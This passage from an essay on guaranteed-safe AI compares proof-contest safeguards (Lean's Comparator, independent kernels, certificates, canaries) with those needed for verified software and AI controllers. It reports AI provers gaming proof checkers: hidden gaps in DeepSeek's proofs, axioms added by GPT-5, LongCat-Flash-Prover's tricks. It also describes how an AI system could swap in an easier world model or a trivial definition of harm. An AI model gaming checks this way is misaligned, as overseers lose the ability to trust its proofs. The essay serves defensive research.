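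The command exposed the hidden gaps in DeepSeek-Prover-V2's PutnamBench proofs, and it would expose the axioms that GPT-5 added. It also catches the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Trail of Bits built on the compiler fault. But it misses faults in the kernel. It lists only one axiom, a standard one, for the "proof" of the theorem that used a malformed number.

The counterpart in guaranteed-safe AI would be a list of everything a safety proof assumes about the world, such as how much rain can enter the water tank. Lean's command would not produce that list, because it reports only axioms. If engineers write the equation for the water level as a definition, or as an assumption inside the theorem, it will not appear in the axiom list, even if it is wrong. They would need a tool that also lists modelling assumptions, ideally with the evidence for each.

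### How Comparator isolates a submission

Comparator, Lean's judging program, assumes that the submitted code may be hostile. Lean's documentation describes these steps:

1. Comparator builds the organisers' file and the solver's file separately, each in a sandbox that limits what running code can change.
2. It exports both results as plain data.
3. It checks that every definition used in the official statement is the same in both exports.
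4. It compares the proof's axioms with the permitted list.
5. It runs the exported submission through Lean's kernel again.

Hostile code can run only in the first step, and only inert data leaves the sandbox. This design stopped the malformed number but not the Collatz "disproof". Comparing definitions would catch a prover that changed the theorem's meaning by editing the surrounding code.

The sandbox has weaknesses too. Organisers must not compile a submission before they run Comparator, because its code could alter the official file. The recommended command also includes a workaround for a sandbox vulnerability in versions of Linux before 7.1.

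This arrangement would carry over almost unchanged. The AI system would send its plan and proof, as data, to a separate machine that holds the specification, the world model and the checker. That machine would confirm that the proof uses exactly those definitions, so the AI system could not substitute an easier world model.

Some contests also let the solver supply a definition, which is riskier. In the documentation's example, the solver must replace a blank with "true" or "false" and prove that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to it. A solver could instead fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove only that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so the documentation requires a further reviewer, possibly human, for every such challenge. Other blanks are harmless. If the task is to name a number greater than 37, any number that passes is a good answer.

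The same distinction applies to safety proofs. An AI system can safely supply the danger score for a probability bound, because the theorem states every condition the score must satisfy. It should not supply the definition of "harm" or "demand", because it could choose one that makes the theorem trivial.

### Adding a second checker

Comparator can also run the exported proof through nanoda, the separately written checker, although the sample configuration leaves this off. A second check takes little computing time. On Lean Kernel Arena, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Nanoda takes 16 minutes, and the fastest checker takes about one.

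Here is how these checks would have done on some of the known cases:

| Known case | Axiom list | Comparator | Comparator with up-to-date nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's unfinished proofs | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Fermat "proof" through the compiler | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Fermat "proof" with a malformed number | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Collatz "disproof" | Missed | Missed | Caught |
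| August 2026 error that nanoda shared | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vacuous miniF2F problem | Missed | Missed | Missed |

In the postmortem that skybrian excerpts, Leonardo de Moura argues that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof in the Collatz case needed two distinct bugs in two programs. Users only have to keep both programs up to date. By the same reasoning, an attacker would have to find another bug for each kernel added, and Lean's developers have promised to invest in more kernels.

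The argument is right as long as the bugs really are distinct. Suppose each of two checkers has a 0.1 probability of containing a fault that an AI system could exploit. If the faults are independent, the probability that both checkers have one is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now suppose that a tenth of the faults are shared. Each checker's 0.1 then splits into 0.01 for a fault they have in common and about 0.09 for a fault of its own. The probability that both can fail is about 0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.018. Extra checkers reduce only the second term:

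| Number of checkers | All faults independent | A tenth of faults shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.010 |

If the checkers share faults, adding more checkers never brings the risk below 0.01. The calculation also assumes that one proof can exploit a different fault in each checker, as Kumar's did.

In bug #14576, lean4lean had inherited the official kernel's fault, while nanoda had a different one. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation". Even checkers written by different people can share a fault, as the official kernel and nanoda did with the August error.

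The Arena's results also suggest shared faults. In late November 2026, nine of its 36 entries accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, making 29 such mistakes in total. Six of the nine accepted the same invalid proof. Two pairs among those six appear to be variants of the same program, and some proofs are harder to reject than others, but if the 29 mistakes were independent, six would rarely fall on the same proof.

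In the discussion opened by GasStationManager, Jason Rute suggested a more thorough kind of independence, in which developers could periodically translate Lean proofs into a different logic, such as Rocq's or Metamath's, and check them there. A second Lean kernel would share any flaw in Lean's rules. A checker for another logic might not, though the translator would then need checking too.

### Proving the checker correct

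A proof that the checker is correct would deal with shared faults directly. Lean4lean's developers are working on one, but *Lean4Lean* (2025), a set of slides about the project, lists it as only partly done. The work has already exposed one soundness bug. But nested inductive types, the source of the Collatz bug, are among the parts still to do, so the unfinished proof gave no protection against that bug. A complete proof should have protected against it, because the developers would have got stuck at the missing check.

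Candle, the verified checker that Kumar helped write, is further along. It checks proofs in HOL Light's logic, which is much simpler than Lean's, so it can't check Lean proofs as they are.

Even a verified checker depends on a correct statement of the logic's rules and on another proof assistant to check its proof of correctness. Lean4lean's proof is in Lean itself, so a bug in Lean could in principle let a wrong proof through, though honest developers are unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. A safety system that relies on formal proofs could use such a checker without adaptation. A system that relies on neural-network verification or probability bounds would first need certificates simple enough for a verified checker to check.

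### What solver contests require

Contests between automatic solvers have dealt with the same problem for longer. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. If it finds one, anyone can check it quickly. An answer of "unsatisfiable" means that no assignment works, and a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments.

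For this reason the organisers stopped taking that answer on trust. According to SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2020), they have required certificates in the tracks for unsatisfiable formulas since 2013, and they extended the rule to the whole Main track in 2020. SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* still requires certificates and disqualifies any solver that gives a wrong answer or a wrong certificate. Formally verified checkers test the certificates, as SAT Competition's *Output Format* explains, and a solver that cannot decide answers "unknown".

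Certificates can slow a solver down. The Parallel track does not require them, but KIT (2026) entered a solver there that checked its proofs in real time. It performed significantly worse overall but gave extremely high confidence in its results. That version also used a different underlying solver, which may explain some of the difference.

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) also relies on penalties. In the table given by Beyer (2024), in *Software Verification and Witness Validation*, a verifier earns or loses these points:

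| Verdict on a program | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | +2 | −32 |
| "Has a fault" | +1 | −16 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

A tool therefore loses far more points for a wrong "correct" verdict than for a missed one, which forgoes only two points. The 2026 SV-COMP results page still refers readers to the 2024 report for the scoring rules, and the 2026 slides for UNSW's *COMP6131 Software Security Analysis* give the same point values.

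The safety counterpart would give no penalty for "unknown" and a very large one for a wrong approval. VNN-COMP's penalty is too small for that, because answering raises the expected score once the chance of being right is above about 94%. If a wrong approval did a million times as much harm as a right one did good, approving would be worthwhile only if the chance of error were below about one in a million.

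A penalty also works only if someone discovers the mistake. SV-COMP's tasks come with an expected answer, but nobody has one for a new AI system. The SAT rule is the better model, because people can check a certificate without knowing the answer in advance.

SV-COMP has moved in that direction. Its verifiers usually have to supply a *witness*, a set of facts that helps a second program, called a validator, confirm the verdict. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the 2026 contest ran 16 validators for C programs on 229,118 witnesses from verifiers. The contest still had no witnesses for some "correct" verdicts, including those on memory safety and data races, which are among the hardest to trust without checking.

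### Trying to refute the statement

None of the safeguards so far tests the official statement itself. Organisers can do this by asking a prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, which would show that the statement is vacuous, or to prove the negation of the whole claim, which would show that it is false.

The contradiction test would have caught mathd_algebra_275, the vacuous miniF2F problem. Neither test would have helped with Erdős Problem 124, because the easier version was both true and meaningful. Even if both tests find no fault, the statement may still have one that the prover could not find.

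Engineers can check a safety proof's assumptions against real measurements, which can catch mistakes that a search for contradictions misses. In the earlier mix-up of centimetres and metres, the contradiction test finds nothing, because some imaginary tank satisfies the starting assumption. Entering the real tank's numbers gives 180 ≤ 2, which makes the mistake obvious. The AI system could be required to pass this check every time it starts before it is allowed to act.

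The counterpart of proving the negation is looking for a bad controller that satisfies the specification. An engineer could use a prover to check whether a controller that empties the tank, or disconnects the town from the grid, meets every rule. If it does, the specification is too weak. Somebody has to think of the bad controller first, though an AI system could propose many candidates.

### Planting false problems

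Canaries, the planted false theorems, can test the whole pipeline. A few might well have revealed LongCat-Flash-Prover's tricks before the jump in its pass rate did. They would not have revealed a vacuous theorem elsewhere in the dataset, because a proof of a vacuous theorem is valid.

GasStationManager proposed a variant in which the training set contains a statement and its negation. If the checker accepts proofs of both, something is wrong. This partly answers Rute's worry that a model may not attempt to prove an obviously false statement. The pair can come from an open problem, so neither statement is obviously false and nobody needs to know which one is false.

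In the same discussion, GasStationManager asked two models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to judge proofs by reading them without Lean. Both noticed the `apply?` gap in DeepSeek's false proof. They also rejected a difficult proof that the checkers had accepted, and o3 reported errors that did not exist. A reviewer like that could flag proofs for a closer look but could not replace the checker.

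Planted proofs test a checker more directly than planted theorems. *ProoVer-2026* (geoff, 2026) announced a contest in July 2026 that gave proof verifiers a mix of valid proofs and "evil" ones with deliberate, tricky errors. The operators of a safety system could likewise send its verifier some plans they know to be unsafe and check that it rejects them.

They could also test the world model against past accidents. If a tank once overflowed in heavy rain, the model should allow that sequence of events. If it rules the sequence out, the model is wrong, whatever anyone has proved with it. This test finds only errors that past accidents reveal, but it is one of the few contest safeguards with a useful counterpart for world models.

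### Reporting faults in public

Lean's developers publish each soundness bug along with its fix, and anyone can download the Arena's 97 invalid proofs and 140 of its valid ones. The security company VulnCheck issued a formal advisory for the Collatz bug, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, which lists a severity score (6.8 out of 10, or "medium"), the affected versions and the names of the four people credited.

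Such notices matter because old versions stay in use. DeepSeek trained with an outdated Lean, and the copy of nanoda that accepted the Collatz proof was a week out of date. But an AI model could also read about a bug in these reports and exploit it against anyone who has not yet updated.

Safety certificates would make public bug reports more valuable. Because a certificate is a file, an operator who learns of a bug in the proof checker can recheck every earlier approval with the repaired version and stop any AI system whose proof now fails, though the operator cannot undo what that system has already done. A public record of faulty specifications and world models would also be useful, but it would be harder to share because a wrong assumption about one town's grid may not apply to another's.

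### Restricting, redesigning and refusing

A safety system has some options that a contest lacks, because its owners choose what they need to prove.

Designers of guaranteed-safe systems can restrict the language in which proofs are written. Lean's developers added a small restriction in August 2026, when they made the kernel reject numbers that need more than 128 megabytes of memory unless a user raises the limit. This keeps the kernel's arithmetic within a well-tested range. A contest that banned nested inductive types or all custom metaprograms would exclude legitimate mathematics. A proof about a water tank needs little more than arithmetic, so its checker could leave out both features, and the Collatz exploit would not have worked without them. Restrictions also help with software verification. Beyer and Strejček complain that C and Java lack a clear formal meaning, and SV-COMP has begun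 to include programs in SV-LIB, a format that has one.

They can also choose a design that is easy to verify, whereas a contest organiser cannot replace a hard theorem with an easy one. Suppose the tank's inlet can raise the water by at most 3 centimetres per second and rain by at most 0.5. If an overflow pipe at the limit can lower the water by 4 centimetres per second, the water cannot rise past the limit, whatever the controller does. The proof then doesn't involve the AI system, and the world model needs only three flow rates, though somebody still has to make sure that the pipe is not blocked.

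Finally, a safety system can refuse whatever is in doubt. The Arena includes 30 corner cases that a checker could reasonably accept or reject. A contest has to settle such cases, since refusing a valid proof is unfair to the person who wrote it. A safety system can instead reject any proof that its checkers don't all accept. Solver contests already have rules of this kind. Under CRIL's rules for the 2026 contest on pseudo-Boolean problems, which are related to SAT, a solver should answer "unsupported" if a problem contains numbers too large for it.

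Refusal works as a safeguard only if the system correctly judges what to refuse. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a program that declines anything outside the part of Lean it supports and is "sound-by-construction" within that part. The program still accepted 2 of the 97 invalid proofs. Refusing must also be safe, as it is when a pumping schedule can wait, but a system controlling a car at speed can't safely refuse to act unless a backup controller can take over.

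### How much protection each part gets

Safeguards from proof contests would improve the checker most. An operator could combine isolation, a restricted language, a verified checker and a second checker for a different logic, each of which covers some failures of the others. None of the Lean exploits described so far would be likely to get past all four. An operator can use this protection only where the guarantee is a formal proof or comes with a certificate.

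Contest safeguards protect the specification less. Comparing definitions stops an AI system from changing the specification, and refutation tests catch some rules that are impossible, vacuous or far too weak. But if everyone forgot to mention voltage, no contest safeguard can detect the omission, because nothing in the formal text is wrong.

The safeguards from proof contests would help least with the world model. Isolation fixes which model the proof uses, real measurements can show that its assumptions don't currently hold, and past accidents can show that it is wrong. The rest of the evidence about the model has to come from observing the physical system, which mathematicians never had to do.

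To illustrate this imbalance with invented numbers, suppose the checker, the specification and the world model each have an independent 10% chance of a serious fault. The chance of at least one fault is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If adding a second checker that shares some faults with the first cuts the risk from checking to 1.8%, the total falls to about 20%. If refutation tests also halve the risk from the specification, the total is still 16%, and most of that comes from the world model.

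## How does the answer differ between verified software and AI acting in the world?

If a checker wrongly accepts a proof in a contest, the organisers can correct the scoreboard. The same mistake in verified software may require repairs to millions of machines, and when an AI system acts on people or equipment, the harm may be permanent. Guaranteed-safe AI includes proposals for both verified software and AI acting in the world, and each kind has its own weak point.

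### What a false acceptance costs

A flaw in software is usually repairable, but users have to install the repair, and it doesn't undo what attackers have already done. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes two examples. Heartbleed, a missing check in a widely used cryptographic library, let attackers copy secret keys from other people's computers. The copying left no trace, so owners could not tell whether their keys had been stolen, and fixing the library did not make a stolen key secret again. In 2015, two researchers took remote control of a Jeep on a highway and disabled its transmission, which led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles.

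For a system that acts continually, the expected harm from a fault in the checker is roughly:

false approvals per hour × hours until someone notices × lasting harm per false approval

In a contest, the last factor is close to zero. Suppose instead that a controller requests approval every 10 seconds and that one approval in 10,000 is false. If nobody notices for 48 hours, the time a false proof has to survive in Max and Thomas's wager, the controller acts on about 1.7 false approvals. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is a wet floor around a water tank, but not if it is a death or the release of a pathogen.

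The middle factor is also likely to be larger outside contests, because routine claims attract less scrutiny than surprising ones. When an AI system solved Erdős Problem 124, Kevin Buzzard immediately wanted somebody to check the statement, and a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract experts. A certificate that the water will stay below 200 centimetres for the next 10 seconds surprises nobody, because thousands of earlier certificates made the same claim and it is usually true. If the proof is invalid but the water stays below the limit anyway, nothing reveals the fault.

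Operators could have experts examine a random 1% of approvals. The sample would leave out a single false approval 99% of the time. If the same fault produced 100 false approvals, the sample would include at least one about 63% of the time, but the experts would still have to recognise it as false.

### Which premise is weakest in each proposal?

The step from "verified" to "safe" needs a correct specification, an adequate world model, a sound checker, and a match between the system that runs and the one that passed. Here are three proposals, from the least exposed to the most:

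| Proposal | Cost of a false acceptance | Weakest premise |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software, such as a firewall | Usually a patch, but stolen data stays stolen | The system that runs is the one the checker examined |
| Controller for one physical system, such as a power grid | Outages, damage or injuries | The world model covers everything that matters |
| Gatekeeper for general AI | Possibly permanent harm on a large scale | The specification captures what people want |

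In his November 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. It would protect connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These connections once used dedicated wires and now use the internet. A firewall's rules mostly concern messages, which the software can inspect exactly, so it needs only a small world model.

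Problems with verified software tend to come from whatever surrounds the proved code, as they did with lean-zip. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, is another example. According to Fisher and colleagues, researchers who fed random programs to C compilers had found 325 bugs by 2011, some of them in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in its front end, which was then unverified, and in its model of the hardware. The researchers spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and in its verified middle stages they did not find the kind of bug they had found in every other compiler. CompCert's developers have since repaired and verified the front end.

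A controller for a physical system depends much more on its world model than verified software does. Dalrymple's original thesis for the Safeguarded AI programme therefore favoured early applications that were "known in principle" and "predictable in principle". Scientists should already understand the system and be able to measure it, and small errors in the starting data should not ruin the prediction. These criteria suit a power grid better than an economy. They make the world model manageable, but they don't rule out an open hatch or a faulty gauge. People can improve a grid's specification by arguing about it, as US regulators did, but they may not notice an omission from the world model until the equipment does something unexpected.

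A gatekeeper for general AI would need both a specification that defines harm and a world model that covers how people behave. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers no to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, because a proof about the real world may fail if our world model is wrong. The specification is probably even weaker than the world model, because measurements can show that a world model is wrong but can't settle what should count as harm.

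The checker is not the weakest premise in any of these proposals. But more capable AI systems are better at finding faults, so the checker of a general gatekeeper would face the most optimization pressure.

### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme has shifted its focus from the most exposed of these proposals to the least exposed. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million over four years to develop a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits.

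Dalrymple's original thesis divided the work into three strands. The first was to build tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second was to train AI systems to use those tools, and the third was to apply the results to tasks such as balancing an electricity grid.

The programme also had a political aim. Dalrymple hoped to persuade rival AI developers that they could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years, and meanwhile earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would be worth. On his simplified model of their incentives, it would then be rational for them to agree to use such AI only with quantitative safety guarantees.

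In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand and redirected the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway. Shortly before applications closed, he had thought it more likely than not that he would select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and Dalrymple quickly agreed.

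ARIA then dropped a planned second call for applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explains on its programme page that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can get an equally dangerous AI system without one.

ARIA (2026) reported on 30 April that Dalrymple had handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years as director and had become a technical adviser. Ammann published a new thesis in May. It gives two reasons for the changes: AI had advanced faster than expected, and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme would therefore try to make society more resilient, starting with secure software.

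None of these reasons concerns AI provers exploiting proof checkers, so the change is not evidence that such exploits defeated the gatekeeper idea. ARIA also did not say the idea was technically impossible. But cancelling the second call means there will be less evidence about guarantees for physical systems. ARIA let the existing first-phase projects on physical systems finish, and Ammann still wants to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

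Under ARIA's current funding call, teams will build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs and clearly stated assumptions. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team will try to break each system.

### What HACMS tested

Both directors cite a precedent for this approach, the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) of the US defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The work had three phases of 18 months each. Professional attackers tested the vehicles at the start and after each phase, and in the early rounds they had six weeks and all the source code. Fisher and colleagues report these results:

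| Test | What the attackers could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Attack the original vehicles | They found serious weaknesses in all of them and took over the quadcopter in flight |
| Phase 1 | Attack the rebuilt quadcopter by radio | They failed to break in |
| Phase 2 | Also run any code they liked in one part of the on-board computer | They destroyed the camera software there but could not affect the flight |
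| Phase 3 | Plant malicious software through a maintenance worker or a camera module | The helicopter stayed inside its permitted zone |

In the first phase, the researchers proved that the quadcopter's software was free of the memory errors that attackers often exploit, and that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. In the second, they left the camera software unverified, because engineers can rarely replace everything in a real vehicle, and used the verified seL4 kernel to isolate it from the critical code. The third phase added a *geofence*, a monitor that overrides the other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area.

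The second phase is the most convincing. The original quadcopter had no security at all, so we cannot tell how much of the first-phase result came from the proofs and how much any competent redesign would have achieved. In the second phase, the attackers started inside the computer and could not get past a barrier that other researchers had proved correct.

HACMS assumed that the hardware worked correctly and left physical attacks on the quadcopter out of scope. Jamming could still stop an operator's messages from arriving. Six weeks without a break-in does not show that one is impossible. The account also comes from people involved in the programme, and Kathleen Fisher, who led it, became chief executive of ARIA in 2026.

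HACMS is limited as a comparison with proof contests mainly because its attackers targeted finished vehicles, and nobody tried to get a false proof past the proof checker. It is therefore good evidence that software can withstand attack when well-chosen properties have been proved in good faith, but it provides no evidence about proofs from an AI system trained to get its proofs accepted. ARIA's new teams will rely on AI for much of their proof work, so they also need the safeguards from proof contests.

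People who verify software have a strong reason to use AI, because a proof can take far more work than the code it covers. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, which took two person-years to design and write. Its proof took another 11 person-years and runs to about 480,000 lines.

### Why Hatfield-Dodds thinks verification is overrated

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that he likes formal verification and wants it in a varied portfolio of safety research, but that many papers claim too much for it. He makes three arguments.

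Hatfield-Dodds argues first that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Second, he argues that the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues only moves the problem, because they now have to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent that time working out directly what could go wrong and why. His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion that DNA synthesisers should have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans, which he estimates would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Andrew Dickson made a similar objection, and Omohundro replied by proposing to verify digital signatures instead.

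The third argument concerns proposals to use AI to write verified software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports them, but he says such work is "not actually a substitute" for work on AI safety. Ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks and will have to deal with the risks. Developers also cannot avoid the problem by building only tools that give advice, because a user can turn such a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answer to a robot.

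Hatfield-Dodds declined an invitation to co-author the 2024 paper. He explained in a comment on the forum LessWrong that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. He challenged readers to write a specification for a biology lab that would block dangerous outcomes without blocking legitimate research on them.

### The case for partial successes

Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro offer the best answer to the third argument in *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 post with the same title as Tegmark's talk. They want AI to replace vulnerable software and hardware with verified versions, which would leave fewer openings for criminals and for AI systems that escape control. This protection doesn't depend on understanding the attacker, because a verified lock or firewall works the same way against a person, a tool or an agent. HACMS is evidence for this in software.

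Their forecasts have been only partly right. They reported that many researchers expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems within about two years, and progress has been at least that impressive. They also described an optimistic scenario in which software vulnerabilities would start to disappear rapidly from 2025, but Ammann wrote in May 2026 that verification had not kept up with the amount of code AI was producing.

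Omohundro also argued in the comments for a stricter rule, under which an AI system that could not write a program or control policy and prove it safe would have "no business taking actions in a dangerous setting". Another commenter replied that applying this rule to every dangerous use would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive". Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer the concern about cost. They argue that developers have to repeat expensive tests for every new model but could reuse a good specification and verification method, so each further system would cost much less to verify. That does not help with tasks for which nobody can write a good specification.

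Progress on physical objects has been slower, as a bet between Hatfield-Dodds and Goldhaber illustrates. The bet concerns one of the post's 14 suggested projects, a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies. Goldhaber wins if the lock exists and experts have tried and failed to pick it by the end of 2027. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000, so Goldhaber needed only about a 9% chance of winning to break even. He later put his chances below 10%, because no relevant project had started in six months. The lack of attempts doesn't show that such a lock is impossible. But even this small project is hard to specify, and commenters asked whether a motorised key with pressure sensors would count as a pick.

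Dalrymple and colleagues argue that verified cybersecurity, geofences, remote kill switches, and verified sensors and actuators may be feasible and useful even if the most ambitious version of their proposal fails. They also recommend several layers of protection, including ordinary testing, so that one layer can stop what another misses. This is a good argument for building these protections, but it does not show that together they would form a gatekeeper, because a firewall cannot stop an AI system from giving harmful advice to someone who is allowed to ask for it.

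The programme's new leadership holds a similar view to Hatfield-Dodds on this point. Ammann writes that how much AI can help people with verification still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. Her thesis lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.
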